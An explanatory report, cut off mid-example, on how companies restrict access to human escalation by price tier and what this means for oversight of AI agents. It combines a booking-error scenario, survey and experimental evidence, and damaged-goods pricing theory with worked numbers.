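# Tiered access to human help and the oversight of AI agents

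## What is human escalation, and why does oversight of AI agents depend on it?

Human escalation means passing a case from an AI agent to a person who has the authority to decide it. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, making purchases or changing accounts, as well as answering questions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act. Many companies that use agents to serve customers sell their products in tiers, which are plans for the same product at different prices, often including a free one. These companies can decide by tier which customers get to reach a person when the agent fails.

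### A wrong cancellation, from start to finish

Suppose a traveller has booked two hotel stays through a travel site, one in March and one in May, and asks the site's AI agent to cancel the March stay. The agent cancels the May stay instead. The traveller sees the confirmation email and objects, but the agent can't get the room back from the hotel, so the traveller asks for a person. The agent transfers the chat to an employee, who reads the conversation, calls the hotel, recovers the May room and cancels the March stay.

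The employee then logs that the agent picked the wrong one of two bookings under the same name. An engineer at the travel site finds several similar entries and changes the agent so that it reads back the dates before it cancels anything. If the problem is in how the underlying AI model handles dates, the site reports it to the company that built the model, which can correct it for every business using the model.

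The company that built the model is the developer. The travel site is the deployer, because it put an agent built on that model in front of users. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The employees who are available to take escalated cases are the human fallback.

Oversight here means people's ability to notice what an agent does wrong, stop or reverse it, and get the cause fixed. In the booking case, the traveller noticed the error, the employee reversed it and the engineer fixed its cause. Without the employee, the traveller couldn't have undone the error, and the engineer might never have heard of it. Oversight depends only partly on human escalation, since a deployer can also test an agent before release, run software that watches its conversations, or give it the means to undo its own actions. But Anthropic notes that many of its findings about how agents behave in use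 could not have come from pre-deployment testing alone.

*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into automatic checks, has a workable test for whether an agent's reply escalates a case. The reply counts if it transfers the user to a live human, opens a ticket that a human specialist will handle, says that a human will get in touch, or links directly to a live chat with a person. Giving out a phone number, an email address or a general support page doesn't count, because the user still has to make contact alone. The test doesn't consider whether the human has the authority to resolve the case. A transfer to someone who can only read out the cancellation policy would pass, even though it would leave the traveller without a room in May.

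### How much agents already do

Customers now commonly use AI to act on their behalf. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Among those who used generative AI, 58% had used it to complete a task for them. Among the business customers in that group, 74% had. These figures cover generative AI in general, so they don't count companies' own agents separately.

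The Agile Brand Guide's *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience* (2026) reports survey results from Talkdesk, a customer-service software company. About 98% of organisations had used AI somewhere in their dealings with customers, but only 15% combined agents with coordination across departments to meet a customer's need from start to finish. The 15% figure deserves some caution because Talkdesk sells products meant to close that gap.

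The figures from Anthropic's own traffic are lower. In a sample of nearly a million actions that agents took through its API, software engineering accounted for almost half and customer service for a few per cent at most. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. The sample covers one developer and ends in early 2026, and agents have spread a good deal since.

The most detailed evidence on an agent and its human fallback working together comes from Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed a randomised experiment there from August 2024, with 647 service workers. Workers in one group supervised an agent that handled standardised chats, and took over when necessary; workers in the other group handled every chat themselves. The supervised agent handled 11,069 chats:

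- It finished 35.0% of them alone.
- Monitoring software passed 44.1% to the worker because the problem went beyond the agent's abilities.
- The software passed on another 8.6% because it detected frustration or doubt in the customer.
- In 12.3% the worker stepped in before the software raised an alarm.

So a person took over roughly two in three chats, even though Alibaba had chosen these chats as suitable for the agent. A current system would presumably finish far more of them alone. But even with a newer agent, this design couldn't show what happens to customers who have nobody to take their case, because every chat had a designated worker.

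Companies are also changing the size and duties of the human staff who serve as the fallback. In another Gartner survey (2026) of 321 customer-service leaders, 31% had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff through the first quarter of 2027, while 85% were expanding the responsibilities of their human staff.

### Three channels between agents and people

People in the field often say an agent has a "human in the loop". This can mean that users can ask for a person, that the agent can stop on its own, or that fault reports reach the developer. These features are easy to confuse, but an agent can have any one of them without the others.

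**The user asks for a person.** This is what the traveller did. The request matters most for errors that the agent has no sign of: as far as the travel site's records go, the agent received an instruction to cancel and cancelled. Customers value this channel, or at least say so. In Gartner's customer survey 87% called it essential that companies using generative AI offer a way to reach a human. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies*, reports a poll of 1,001 American adults in which more than half admitted trying to get around a chatbot, many of them by yelling "human" or "person" down the phone. (Parloa, which sells AI service agents, commissioned the poll.)

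A deployer can obstruct a customer's request for a human without refusing it, by sending the customer back through the same menu. The support industry uses the term "deflection" for ending a contact without a person handling it, whether or not the customer's problem was solved. Gartner (2026) advises against chatbots that work as "containment traps" and recommends a visible path to a human, with the information already collected passed along.

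An agent that stops of its own accord may hand the case to the deployer's staff. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes how three commercial products do this. Microsoft's Copilot Studio sends the human representative the conversation history and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary through a workflow, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. Passing on this information does not establish that the person who receives the case understands it.

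The timing of a handover also seems to matter. When Taobao's software handed over a chat for technical reasons, customers came back about the same issue no more often than after comparable chats that a human handled throughout. When it handed over a chat because the customer was already frustrated, they came back 6 percentage points more often. Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to late intervention and to workers making less effort in such chats. But this is a comparison of matched chats, and some of the frustrated customers may have had harder problems.

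An agent can also ask for approval before it acts, usually from the user. Asking the user to confirm the May dates would have prevented the wrong cancellation without involving staff. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider* (2026) treats this as a design problem for any firm whose agent both talks to customers and changes records: the firm has to decide when the agent proceeds, when it asks a question, and when it reasons further before an irreversible change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues more generally that developers can choose how much an agent does without involving its user, whatever the agent's capabilities.

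Coding agents provide the best data on approval. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code must ask before it modifies code or systems, but users can grant standing permission for routine tasks, according to *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often (in around 9% of turns, against 5% for new users), which Anthropic interprets as a shift towards active monitoring. That's plausible for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works, but a traveller who has switched off confirmations may not discover a booking mistake until they arrive at the hotel.

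**The employee passes on a report of the fault.** This channel protects later customers. It doesn't help the traveller, whose room has already been either restored or lost. It can also fail when everything else works, for example if the employee restores the room but doesn't record the fault.

The developer in particular depends on others to pass the report along. Anthropic says that it can't reliably link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, and that a deployer may have later human review that Anthropic can't observe. To the developer, canceling the wrong booking would therefore look much like canceling the right one. The employee corrects the mistake inside the travel site's systems, and the developer learns of the correction only if someone there reports it.

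### What a price plan can switch off

The user's request for a person is the easiest form of escalation for a seller to remove from a plan. The seller leaves live chat or the phone line out of the cheap tier, or includes it with a longer wait. For some errors, a long wait has the same effect as no access. The May room, for example, can be recovered only until the hotel sells it to someone else.

On a tier without human fallback, the agent also can't hand a case over, because there is nobody to receive it. The software may still detect that a case is beyond the agent, but it can offer at most a help page.

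User approval is different because it takes the user's time and none of the support staff's. A seller could remove it from a cheap plan but would save no staff time. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets OpenAI's agents pay for things, kept user approval when it moved to a cheaper plan. OpenAI launched it in November 2026 for American subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan, and *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a security check for every purchase. In December, OpenAI extended Wallet to the cheaper Plus plan, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) still describes purchases as needing the user's approval. This is a single case, and both plans are paid.

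A support plan can reduce fault reports without mentioning them. If the people who handle escalated cases also write the reports, then no reports will come from customers who never reach those people. Feedback buttons and automatic monitoring may make up some of the loss, but how much is an open question.

### Company agents and personal agents

The travel site's agent is a company agent, which the deployer provides to its own customers. A personal agent is bought by the user and acts for them at many different companies. OpenAI's Dots are an example. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user connects and within limits the user sets.

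Customers already take many of their service problems to outside tools. Gartner (2026) found that customers resolving a service issue are about three times more likely to use third-party generative AI, such as ChatGPT, than the company's own chatbot. They are probably often seeking advice rather than asking the AI to act for them, since Gartner adds that customers still go to the company when they need to make a transaction.

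With a company agent, the deployer supplies the human fallback. It owns the agent, the booking record and the support desk, so one employee can both restore the room and report the fault to the people who maintain the agent. With a personal agent, no single company can do both. If the traveller's own agent had cancelled the May stay, the travel site would have to restore the booking and the agent's seller would have to repair the agent. The site's records might also show only an ordinary customer cancellation.

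Current payment arrangements follow this split. With ChatGPT Wallet, businesses keep control of returns and customer service, and users keep their card's protections for eligible disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). Link, the payments company Stripe's digital wallet, sends users of its agent wallet to the merchant first and may help afterwards if the merchant gives no refund. Its grounds for a refund include a charge that went through without the user's biometric approval, so a traveller who approved the wrong flight with a fingerprint would have a weaker case. Users who have trouble with the agent itself can contact the support desk of the company that sells it. At OpenAI, a new support chat starts with a virtual assistant, and a human may join if the assistant can't resolve the issue.

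A merchant can also refuse to deal with personal agents at all. United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it was barring them from making reservations (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*), and the ban extends to servicing tickets (Schlappig, 2026, *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*). The law doesn't clearly assign the loss when someone's agent makes a costly mistake, and Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls that person's protections "murky".

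The split changes what a tier can restrict. A cheap plan from the seller of a personal agent can cut off the traveller's access to the people who could correct the agent, but not to the hotel's front desk, so the traveller may still get the room back. On a company agent's cheap tier, the traveller may lose access to both.

### The two questions

Firms may have a reason to make human help worse on cheap tiers besides saving the cost of providing it. Economists use the term "damaged goods" for versions that a seller makes worse on purpose, even though this saves no money, so that customers who can pay more will choose the expensive version.

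A firm's motive for doing this doesn't determine whether oversight suffers. A free user whose booking was wrongly cancelled is equally stuck whether the company was saving on wages or steering people towards a more expensive plan. And a firm might deliberately degrade its cheap tier yet still learn of every important fault, if customers on the expensive tier encounter and report the same faults. The motive matters more for choosing a remedy. Cheaper human help would ease a problem of cost, but a firm that gains from the difference between tiers would have reason to preserve that difference.

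Neither Gartner's surveys nor the Taobao experiment compares customers on different plans, so part of the answer has to come from economic theory and from industries such as telecoms and banking. Applying that part to AI agents is an inference.

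## When does it pay a firm to sell a deliberately worse version?

When a firm sells one product at a single price, setting the price high loses the customers who can't or won't pay it, and setting it low undercharges those who would have paid far more. The firm would like to charge each customer what the product is worth to them, but it usually can't tell who values it most. It can instead offer several versions at different prices and let customers sort themselves. Economists call this second-degree price discrimination, or versioning when the versions differ in quality.

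The French engineer Jules Dupuit discussed this practice in 1849, before it had its current name. Railways were running third-class carriages without roofs, even though a roof would have cost little. He argued that the companies did this to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling third.

### Two constraints on the seller

*Screening with Product Mismatch* (2026) traces the modern theory to Mussa and Rosen (1978) and Maskin and Riley (1984). In the basic model a single seller faces customers who agree on which version is better but differ in how much they would pay for the improvement. With two kinds of customer and two versions, two conditions limit the prices:

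- **Participation constraint:** the cheap version must be worth at least its price to the customers with low valuations, or they won't buy anything.
- **Self-selection constraint:** the customers with high valuations must still prefer the expensive version at its price to the cheap version at its price.

Because of the self-selection constraint, improving the cheap version costs the seller money even when the improvement costs nothing to produce. It makes the cheap version more tempting to high-valuation customers, so the seller has to cut the expensive version's price to keep them from switching. Worsening the cheap version lets the seller charge more for the expensive one. The seller has no such reason to worsen the expensive version, so in the standard result the top buyers get full quality and buyers below them get less than would be efficient.

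Ghose and Sundararajan (2005), in *Software Versioning and Quality Degradation*, give a compact formula for the size of this distortion. In their model quality costs nothing to produce, and a customer of type $\theta$ values extra quality up to the level $\theta$ but no further. If a fraction $f_1$ of customers has the high taste $\theta_1$ and a fraction $f_2$ has the low taste $\theta_2$, the most profitable quality levels are

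$$s_1 = \theta_1, \qquad s_2 = \theta_2 - \frac{f_1}{f_2}(\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

Suppose the tastes are 10 and 8 and the two groups are equally large. The seller gives the high group quality 10 and the low group quality 6, although the low group values quality up to 8 and the seller could supply it for free. If there were four high customers for every low one, the formula would give the low group a quality of zero, and the seller would drop the cheap version.

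The result depends heavily on how customers value quality. Mussa and Rosen assumed that a customer's valuation is their taste multiplied by quality. Under that assumption, a seller should offer only one version if extra quality costs nothing to produce, as with most software features. Wei and Nault (2013), in *Monopoly Versioning of Information Goods When Consumers Have Group Tastes*, call this surprising because software companies with a near-monopoly do sell several editions.

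### Printers and processors

Some firms have paid extra to make a product worse. In 1990 IBM introduced the LaserPrinter E, which printed 5 pages a minute, half the speed of the ordinary LaserPrinter. The two had the same printing engine, but the cheaper one had added firmware that inserted pauses. *PC Magazine* discovered the pauses, according to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017). Hahn notes in *Damaged Durable Goods* (2002) that the slower printer clearly cost more to make, so production costs can't explain its lower price. Intel made its 486SX processor by disabling the part of a working 486DX that did fast arithmetic.

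Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, were the first to model this behaviour formally. According to Hahn, the important change from the older theory was to let customers differ in how badly the damage hurts them. Damage can then be profitable, but roughly only if it hurts high-valuation customers much more than low-valuation ones. Deneckere and McAfee also found that introducing a damaged version can be a Pareto improvement, where some people gain and nobody loses. In that case the seller makes more money, some customers can afford the product for the first time, and the others may pay less than before.

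Hahn considers the condition for profitable damage "somewhat unnatural" and doubts that it can explain so many real examples. He adds a second motive for durable goods. Once a firm has sold its printer to everyone willing to pay a high price, it is tempted to cut the price, and customers who expect the cut will wait for it. Selling a damaged version early to customers who value the printer less removes most of the reason for a later cut. This motive probably matters less for AI agents, because customers usually pay for them by the month, and Hahn shows that a firm that rents out its product has only the price-discrimination motive. An AI company would therefore have to meet the stricter condition.

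### A worked example

Suppose a company sells an AI booking agent to 100 high users, such as small businesses that book staff travel every day, and 100 low users, who book an occasional holiday. With human fallback, the service is worth 50 a month to a high user and 20 to a low user. Without it, the service is worth 25 and 18. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that human fallback costs the company nothing. Real staff do cost money, but ignoring that cost isolates the pricing motive.

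If the company sells only the version with fallback, it can charge 50 and earn 5,000 from the high users, or charge 20 and earn 4,000 from everyone. It charges 50, so the low users get no service.

Now the company adds a version without fallback. The most it can charge low users is 18. But this version is worth 25 to high users, so they would gain 7 by buying it at that price. To keep them on the better version, the company has to leave them a gain of at least 7 on that one, so it can charge no more than 43 for it. Revenue is 4,300 from the high users and 1,800 from the low users, or 6,100 in total.

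This is a weak form of the Pareto improvement that Deneckere and McAfee described. The company earns 1,100 more, and each high user pays 7 less. The low users now have a service, but they are no better off because they pay exactly what it is worth to them.

The company can earn even more by making the cheap version worse. Suppose it hides the help pages and slows the agent's replies, so that the cheap version is now worth 18 to a high user and 16 to a low user. It has to cut the price of the cheap version to 16. But a high user who switched to it would now gain only 2, so the company can raise the price of the better version to 48. Revenue rises to 6,400.

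Nobody on either plan gains from this second round of damage. High users pay 5 more for the same service, and low users pay 2 less for a service that is worth 2 less to them. The total value that users get from the service, before subtracting what they pay, falls from 6,800 to 6,600. The company profits because it can charge each of the 100 high users 1 more for every 1 that the cheap version loses in value to high users, but has to charge all 200 users 1 less for every 1 that it loses in value to low users. With equal numbers of high and low users, more damage raises profit as long as it lowers the cheap version's value to high users by more than twice as much as its value to low users.

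So the theory predicts that a firm may keep degrading the cheap plan even after removing the feature from it.

### When low users would have had a person anyway

In the first example, versioning brings in customers whom the single price had shut out. But if there are more low users, with 300 of them and 100 high users, the best single price for the version with fallback is 20, which earns 8,000, compared with 5,000 at a price of 50. At 20, everyone has the service and can reach a person.

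The company still prefers to offer two versions. At prices of 43 and 18 it earns 4,300 from the high users and 5,400 from the low users, or 9,700 in total. But it does this by taking the fallback away from 300 people who would have had it under a single price. The fallback was worth 2 to each of them, so the change destroys 600 of value. The company gains 1,700, and the high users together lose 2,300 because each now pays 43 instead of 20.

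The low users break even if we count only what users themselves would pay. They used to pay 20 for something worth 20 to them, and now they pay 18 for something worth 18. That calculation leaves out anyone else affected by an uncorrected error, such as later users who run into the same fault.

Under the example's valuations, this case covers a wide range of markets. With 100 high users, a firm charging a single price would set it low enough to include the low users if there were more than 150 of them. Selling two versions is more profitable than selling one until there are 1,150 low users. Between those numbers, low users lose the human fallback they would have had if the firm sold only one version. A law against the stripped version would restore it, but if there were only 100 low users, the law would price them out of the service.

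Hahn notes in a footnote that the effect on welfare is the opposite of the usual one when low-valuation buyers would have got the full product anyway. He then sets this case aside as uninteresting, as he says Deneckere and McAfee do. For access to human help, it is arguably the more important case, because people lose something they would have had.

Real customers' valuations span a continuous range rather than falling into two groups, so both effects can occur together. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, analyses such a market and finds that total sales rise whenever it is profitable to offer the damaged version. His equations also imply that the firm sells the full version to fewer people than it would at a single price. Some customers who would otherwise have bought nothing buy the damaged version, and so do some who would otherwise have bought the full one.

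### Which kinds of damage pay

McAfee's main result is an exact test for when damage is profitable. Let $v$ be what the full version is worth to a customer, $\lambda(v)$ what the damaged version is worth to the same customer, and $c$ the cost of producing either. Selling both versions pays if the ratio

$$\frac{\lambda(v)-c}{v-c}$$

falls as $v$ rises, around the price that the firm would charge for the full version alone. If the ratio stays constant or rises throughout, the firm should sell one version. When cost is zero, the ratio is just the share of value that survives the damage. In the booking example, low users keep 90% of the value when they lose human fallback and high users keep 50%, so removing it pays.

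Damage that removes the same proportion of value for everyone never pays. Suppose that removing the fallback cut the service's value by 40% for everyone, to 30 for a high user and 12 for a low user. The company could sell the cheap version at 12, but a high user would then gain 18 by switching to it, so the company could charge no more than 32 for the better version. Revenue would be 4,400, less than the 5,000 from a single version. Damage that takes the same amount from every customer fails too, because it removes a larger share of the value for low users.

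The table compares kinds of damage for the market of 100 high and 100 low users. The company earns 5,000 if it sells only the undamaged version.

| Value of cheap version to a high / low user | Share of value lost, high / low | Best prices for the two versions | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 18 | 50% / 10% | 43 and 18 | 6,100 |
| 18 / 16 | 64% / 20% | 48 and 16 | 6,400 |
| 30 / 12 | 40% / 40% | 32 and 12 | 4,400 |
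| 42 / 12 | 16% / 40% | 20 and 12 | 3,200 |
| 20 / 20 | 60% / 0% | 50 and 20 | 7,000 |

The last row is what McAfee calls the ideal crimp. He uses "crimping" to mean disabling features to price discriminate. The ideal crimp leaves the cheap version fully useful to low users and makes it as useless as possible to high users. The seller then earns as much as if it knew each customer's valuation and charged accordingly.

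*When Is Price Discrimination Profitable?* (Anderson and Dana, 2009) proves a more general version of this result. In McAfee's summary, versioning pays if customers' valuations are log-supermodular and doesn't pay if they are log-submodular. Log-supermodular means that a given improvement in quality raises the product's value by a larger percentage for customers who value it more. In the first booking example, adding human fallback doubles the value for high users and raises it by about 11% for low users. In the proportional example, it raises the value by about 67% for both, so the company gains nothing from versioning.

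This suggests that, for AI agents, one would have to measure whether the people who pay most also lose the largest share of the service's value when they can't reach a person. It could plausibly go either way. A business that makes hundreds of bookings a month has a lot at stake in each failure that its staff can't resolve, but it may also have an employee who can ring the hotel. A person with one holiday booked and little money may lose nearly everything they were paying for if the agent cancels it. If light users lose the larger share, the theory predicts that a firm won't remove human help merely to steer people to a more expensive plan. *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (2025) also stresses that using a particular product feature to separate customers isn't always optimal.

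### Wasted time as a form of damage

One of McAfee's examples of damage is a grocery coupon, which works by wasting the customer's time. The discounted product is the ordinary product plus the chore of finding the coupon. If the chore takes $t$ hours, a customer with valuation $v$ and an hourly value of time $w(v)$ loses $t \cdot w(v)$. The coupon is profitable if that loss, as a fraction of the gain from the purchase, rises with the customer's valuation. The same calculation would apply to a long queue for a support agent, which is a hassle cost, meaning the time, effort and frustration of getting a problem dealt with. A queue sorts customers only if high-paying customers lose proportionally more by waiting.

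Consultants had told McAfee that FedEx deliberately held back second-day packages so that customers who needed speed wouldn't risk the cheaper service. To test this, in March 2006 he posted a next-day and a second-day package together from Pasadena to each of four addresses. Three of the second-day packages sat in a Los Angeles facility for a day, then reached their destinations in another day. He concluded that FedEx wasn't holding back every second-day package but might be holding back some. Four pairs of packages are too few to establish more than that, and FedEx could also have used the idle day to smooth out its workload.

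The theory fits some other products better. Business travellers want to be home at weekends, so a Saturday-night stay requirement on cheap air fares bothers them much more than holidaymakers. McAfee also thinks the Home edition of Windows XP mostly lacked features that only larger organisations wanted. But he admits his theory is "not very helpful" for understanding the editions of Microsoft Office 2003. The Standard edition included Excel and PowerPoint, which home users probably valued little, and left out a brochure-making program that some of them would have liked.

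A cheaper version may also suit some people better. *Screening with Product Mismatch* gives the example of a lightweight AI model, which is good enough for routine tasks, while a more capable model adds delay and cost to simple questions. Wei and Nault describe Kurzweil's voice-recognition software, which came in seven versions, including one with legal vocabulary for lawyers and another for surgeons that cost a hundred times as much as the entry-level one. Lawyers had little use for the surgical vocabulary, so the company could sell to both groups without making the product worse for either. Human fallback is different, because hardly anyone is worse off for being able to reach a person, so a plan without it is a lower-quality plan.

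Recent theory suggests that digital sellers have many ways to sort customers like this. *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (2026) shows that the most profitable menu typically has many versions when adding another costs little, and its main examples are cloud computing, software and streaming. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) studies platforms that can worsen a plan both by offering fewer or lower-quality items and by showing annoying advertisements. An AI company could similarly combine a weaker model, usage limits and slower human help. If a weaker model already keeps high users away from the cheap plan, the company gains less from also removing human help, so plans in different tiers won't necessarily differ in the human help they include.

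### What competition changes

All of this assumes that the seller has market power. McAfee points out that a competitive market would offer only the undamaged version if damage saves nothing, because a rival could sell the better product at the same cost. In the booking example, suppose a rival offers the agent with human fallback at 18, the price of the first company's cheap version. A low user who switched would come out 2 ahead instead of breaking even, and a high user would come out 32 ahead instead of 7. The first company would keep its high users only if switching cost each of them more than 25.

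A business may find it hard to switch AI agents once it has connected one to its calendars and payment accounts, trained its staff on it, or stored years of bookings with it. A firm's motive to damage its cheap plan therefore depends less on how many companies sell AI agents than on how easily customers can switch between them.

Even imperfect competition can remove the distortion. Armstrong and Vickers (2001), in *Competitive Price Discrimination*, study firms that compete for customers who have some attachment to one firm or another. If competition is strong enough that everyone buys from some firm, and a customer's attachment is unrelated to their taste for the product, each firm does best by charging its cost plus a fixed margin. Customers who value quality more then pay no extra markup for it, so the firm has no reason to make the cheap version worse. Both conditions are demanding, and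 the second may fail for AI agents if the heaviest users also find it hardest to switch firms.

A rival that offers better human help also has to make customers aware of it. Customers can easily compare prices and features, but they may not find out how good a company's human help is until something goes wrong. A company that gives everyone good help may therefore struggle to win customers with it, even in a crowded market.

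### What happens when customers find out

The basic theory assumes that customers care only about what they get and what they pay. Gershoff, Kivetz and Keinan tested this in six experiments in *Consumer Response to Versioning* (2011) and found that people also care how the firm produced the cheap version.

The first experiment used the IBM case. The researchers asked 76 people to choose between two equally fast printers from competing brands, one of which also made a faster model. They told one group that this brand made its faster printer by adding a chip to the slow one, told another that it made its slow printer by adding a chip to the fast one, and told a third nothing about production. On a seven-point scale of unfairness, people rated the brand's method 4.7 when it slowed a printer down, 3.4 when it sped one up and 3.3 when they knew nothing about production. On a thirteen-point scale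 where higher numbers favoured the competitor, the average preference was 5.1 without production information and 9.2 when people learned that the brand had slowed its printer down, although the printer was the same in every condition.

The second experiment tested whether people object less to a practice when it is common. The 135 participants, from a national online panel, considered a smartphone maker that disabled features with a few lines of code. They rated this at 5.0 for unfairness when they knew nothing about how common it was, and at 4.1 when they read that well-known electronics companies did much the same. Their intention to buy was low in both cases, at 2.1 out of 7 in the first and 3.2 in the second.

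In the other four experiments, Gershoff and colleagues made the two versions seem less alike. People minded the damage less when the cheap music player came in a different colour from the expensive one, or when different shops sold the fast and slow printers. In a test with 84 students, they rated the unfairness at 3.7 when the manufacturer removed and destroyed a working memory chip, and at 4.7 when it cut the connection and left the chip inside. This counts against the idea that people simply dislike waste, because destroying the chip wastes more.

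These were hypothetical purchases of electronics, and the researchers told participants exactly how the company had made the cheap version. A user on an AI agent's cheap plan normally sees only that there is no button for reaching a person. The researchers attribute the objection to people's expectation that a better version costs more to make, when in fact the firm has spent extra to make something worse. A plan without human help fits that expectation, because people know that staff cost money. It would therefore probably seem fairer than the slowed printer, even if the company's real motive was the same. If users learned that a company had added menus to keep them away from staff who were free to help, I would expect a reaction closer to the one against IBM's method.

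Anger about damaged products has sometimes cost firms money. Gershoff and colleagues report that the American phone company Verizon disabled most of the Bluetooth features on a Motorola phone and later paid more than $10 million to settle a class action. Customers can also easily discover that a limit is artificial. According to the University of Groningen, Tesla sold a 60 kWh car that had the same battery as the 75 kWh model, with its capacity limited by software. When people had to evacuate parts of Florida in 2017, owners of the cheaper car found that they had the full 75 kWh.

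### Evidence from software sales

Of the products that have been well studied, software is the most similar to AI plans, since a company can switch off a feature at almost no cost. Ghose and Sundararajan followed 108 versions of 45 software titles on Amazon from November 2004 to May 2005, recording prices and sales ranks every eight hours. Amazon didn't publish the number of copies sold, so they estimated sales by buying copies of several titles and seeing how far the ranks moved. They then asked what differences in quality would explain the prices and sales if the sellers were following the theory.

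Their estimates put the inferior versions between 8% and 56% below the best version of the same title. The average gap was about 27% for titles with two versions. For titles with three, it was about 21% for the middle version and 44% for the lowest. This matches the theory's prediction that adding a third version brings neighbouring versions closer together but pushes the lowest one further down.

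Reviewers saw much smaller differences in quality than the model implied. For titles with two versions, the better one had 38% more quality on average according to the model, but editors at the technology site CNET scored it only 7% higher. For titles with three versions, the gap between the best and worst was 79% in the model and 10% in the editors' scores. Ghose and Sundararajan suggest that the theory may exaggerate the differences, or that review scores may understate them. Reviewers may also judge a basic edition by what they expect from one.

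A bigger limitation is that the study assumes the theory is true. Its quality estimates come from equations that treat each seller as a monopolist who has already chosen the most profitable versions, so they can't show that sellers worsened products in order to price discriminate. The monopoly assumption also fits this sample poorly, because the sample includes direct competitors such as Norton AntiVirus and McAfee VirusScan, and Quicken and Microsoft Money. All four were sold in more than one version, which suggests that the usual level of competition in software markets doesn't end versioning, even if it limits how much a firm can gain from it. Economists have also estimated quality degradation in cable television, where local monopolies were common and the theory's assumptions fit better.

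## Does the theory apply to human help, which costs money to provide?

The main objection to calling missing human help a damaged good is that leaving it out saves the company money, whereas IBM saved nothing by slowing down its printer. A company that leaves human help out of its cheap plan no longer pays staff to deal with those customers' problems. The plan may be cheaper for the same reason that a hotel room without breakfast is cheaper, and in that case the company is just pricing according to cost.

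Whether the objection holds depends on how the cost of the help compares with its value to the people who go without it. In the previous section's booking example, human fallback cost the company nothing and raised the monthly value of the service from 25 to 50 for each of 100 high users and from 18 to 20 for each of 100 low users. The versions below keep those valuations and add a cost.

### When the help costs more than it is worth

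Suppose fallback costs the company 3 a month per user who has it. Giving it to the low users would cost 300 but be worth only 200 to them, so withholding it is efficient by their own valuations. Even a company with no interest in steering anyone to a more expensive plan would leave it out, and low users would choose to go without it if they had to pay the full cost.

Now suppose the fallback costs 1 per user. Providing it to the low users would cost 100 and be worth 200 to them. The company could add it to the cheap plan, raise the price from 18 to 20, and earn 100 more from the low users. But the two plans would then be the same, and nobody would pay 43 for the expensive one. The company would earn 23 less from each high user, or 2,300 less in total. So it leaves the fallback out of the cheap plan to protect the premium price, and the low users go without help that is worth more than it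 costs.

These two situations look identical from the outside, because in both the company charges 43 and 18 and leaves human help out of the cheap plan. The price gap doesn't distinguish them either. Subwiki's *Price discrimination* gives the economist George Stigler's definition, under which a firm discriminates when the ratio of price to marginal cost differs between its goods. The example meets that definition in both situations, since the plans differ by 25 in price and by only 3 or 1 in cost. A high premium price therefore shows that the company has market power over its high users, but not that low users are getting less than they would be willing to pay for.

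### Selling one contact at a time

A company could also sell human help by the case. If every user needs a person once in ten months, a cost of 1 a month means each case costs the company 10. A low user who values fallback at 2 a month should be willing to pay up to 20 for a person when the agent fails. If cost were the only reason for leaving human help out of the cheap plan, the company should be willing to sell that user help with a single case for 10 or slightly more.

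High users could also buy single contacts. They could take the cheap plan, pay 10 whenever they needed a person, and get the full service for an average of 19 a month instead of 43. To keep the premium price at 43, the company would have to charge at least 250 for a case that costs it 10, and no low user would pay that.

A company that refuses to sell a single contact anywhere near cost is therefore probably protecting a premium price. The refusal doesn't always hurt low users. If each case cost 30, the company would still refuse, because high users could otherwise get the full service for 21 a month. But low users wouldn't have bought a contact at 30.

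A company may also have more innocent reasons to refuse. It has to keep staff available whether or not anyone buys, so the true cost of a case includes some of their idle time. Customers may resent paying to fix the company's own mistake, and a company that profited from each contact would earn more when its agent failed more often. A refusal is therefore weak evidence by itself, but a very high price for a single contact is harder to explain innocently, unless the contact comes with something else.

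### How a queue separates customers

Most plans include some human help, but customers on the cheaper ones wait longer for it. Some of the wait may come from a shortage of staff. The rest may be what economists call strategic delay, which a company adds on purpose. Afèche (2013), in *Incentive-Compatible Revenue Management in Queueing Systems*, analysed a queue with patient and impatient customers whom the company can't tell apart. He showed that the queue order that minimises the total cost of waiting doesn't always bring in the most revenue. The company may earn more by serving impatient customers first and making patient ones wait longer than they need to.

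*Optimal Price and Delay Differentiation in Large-Scale Queueing Systems* extends this to operations with many servers, which are the support staff in this case. Each customer compares the full cost of the two queues, meaning the price plus the cost of waiting. If the fast queue has price $p_1$ and wait $d_1$, the slow queue has price $p_2$ and wait $d_2$, and an hour's wait costs an impatient customer $c_1$, then impatient customers choose the fast queue as long as

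$$p_1 + c_1 d_1 \le p_2 + c_1 d_2.$$

This is the self-selection constraint again, with waiting time in place of quality. The paper first solves a simplified version that ignores random congestion. In that version, the fast queue should have no wait, because the company earns nothing from the wait and could charge more for a quicker answer. The slow queue should have a wait just long enough to stop impatient customers from switching, so that $p_1 = p_2 + c_1 d_2$. The company then checks how much longer slow-queue customers already wait because staff are busy, and adds only enough delay to make up any shortfall.

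In an invented example, 100 impatient customers each value an immediate answer at 50, and 100 patient customers each value it at 20. An hour's wait reduces the answer's value by 10 for each impatient customer and by 2 for each patient one. The company has plenty of staff. With a single queue, the most it can earn is 5,000, by charging 50 and serving only the impatient customers.

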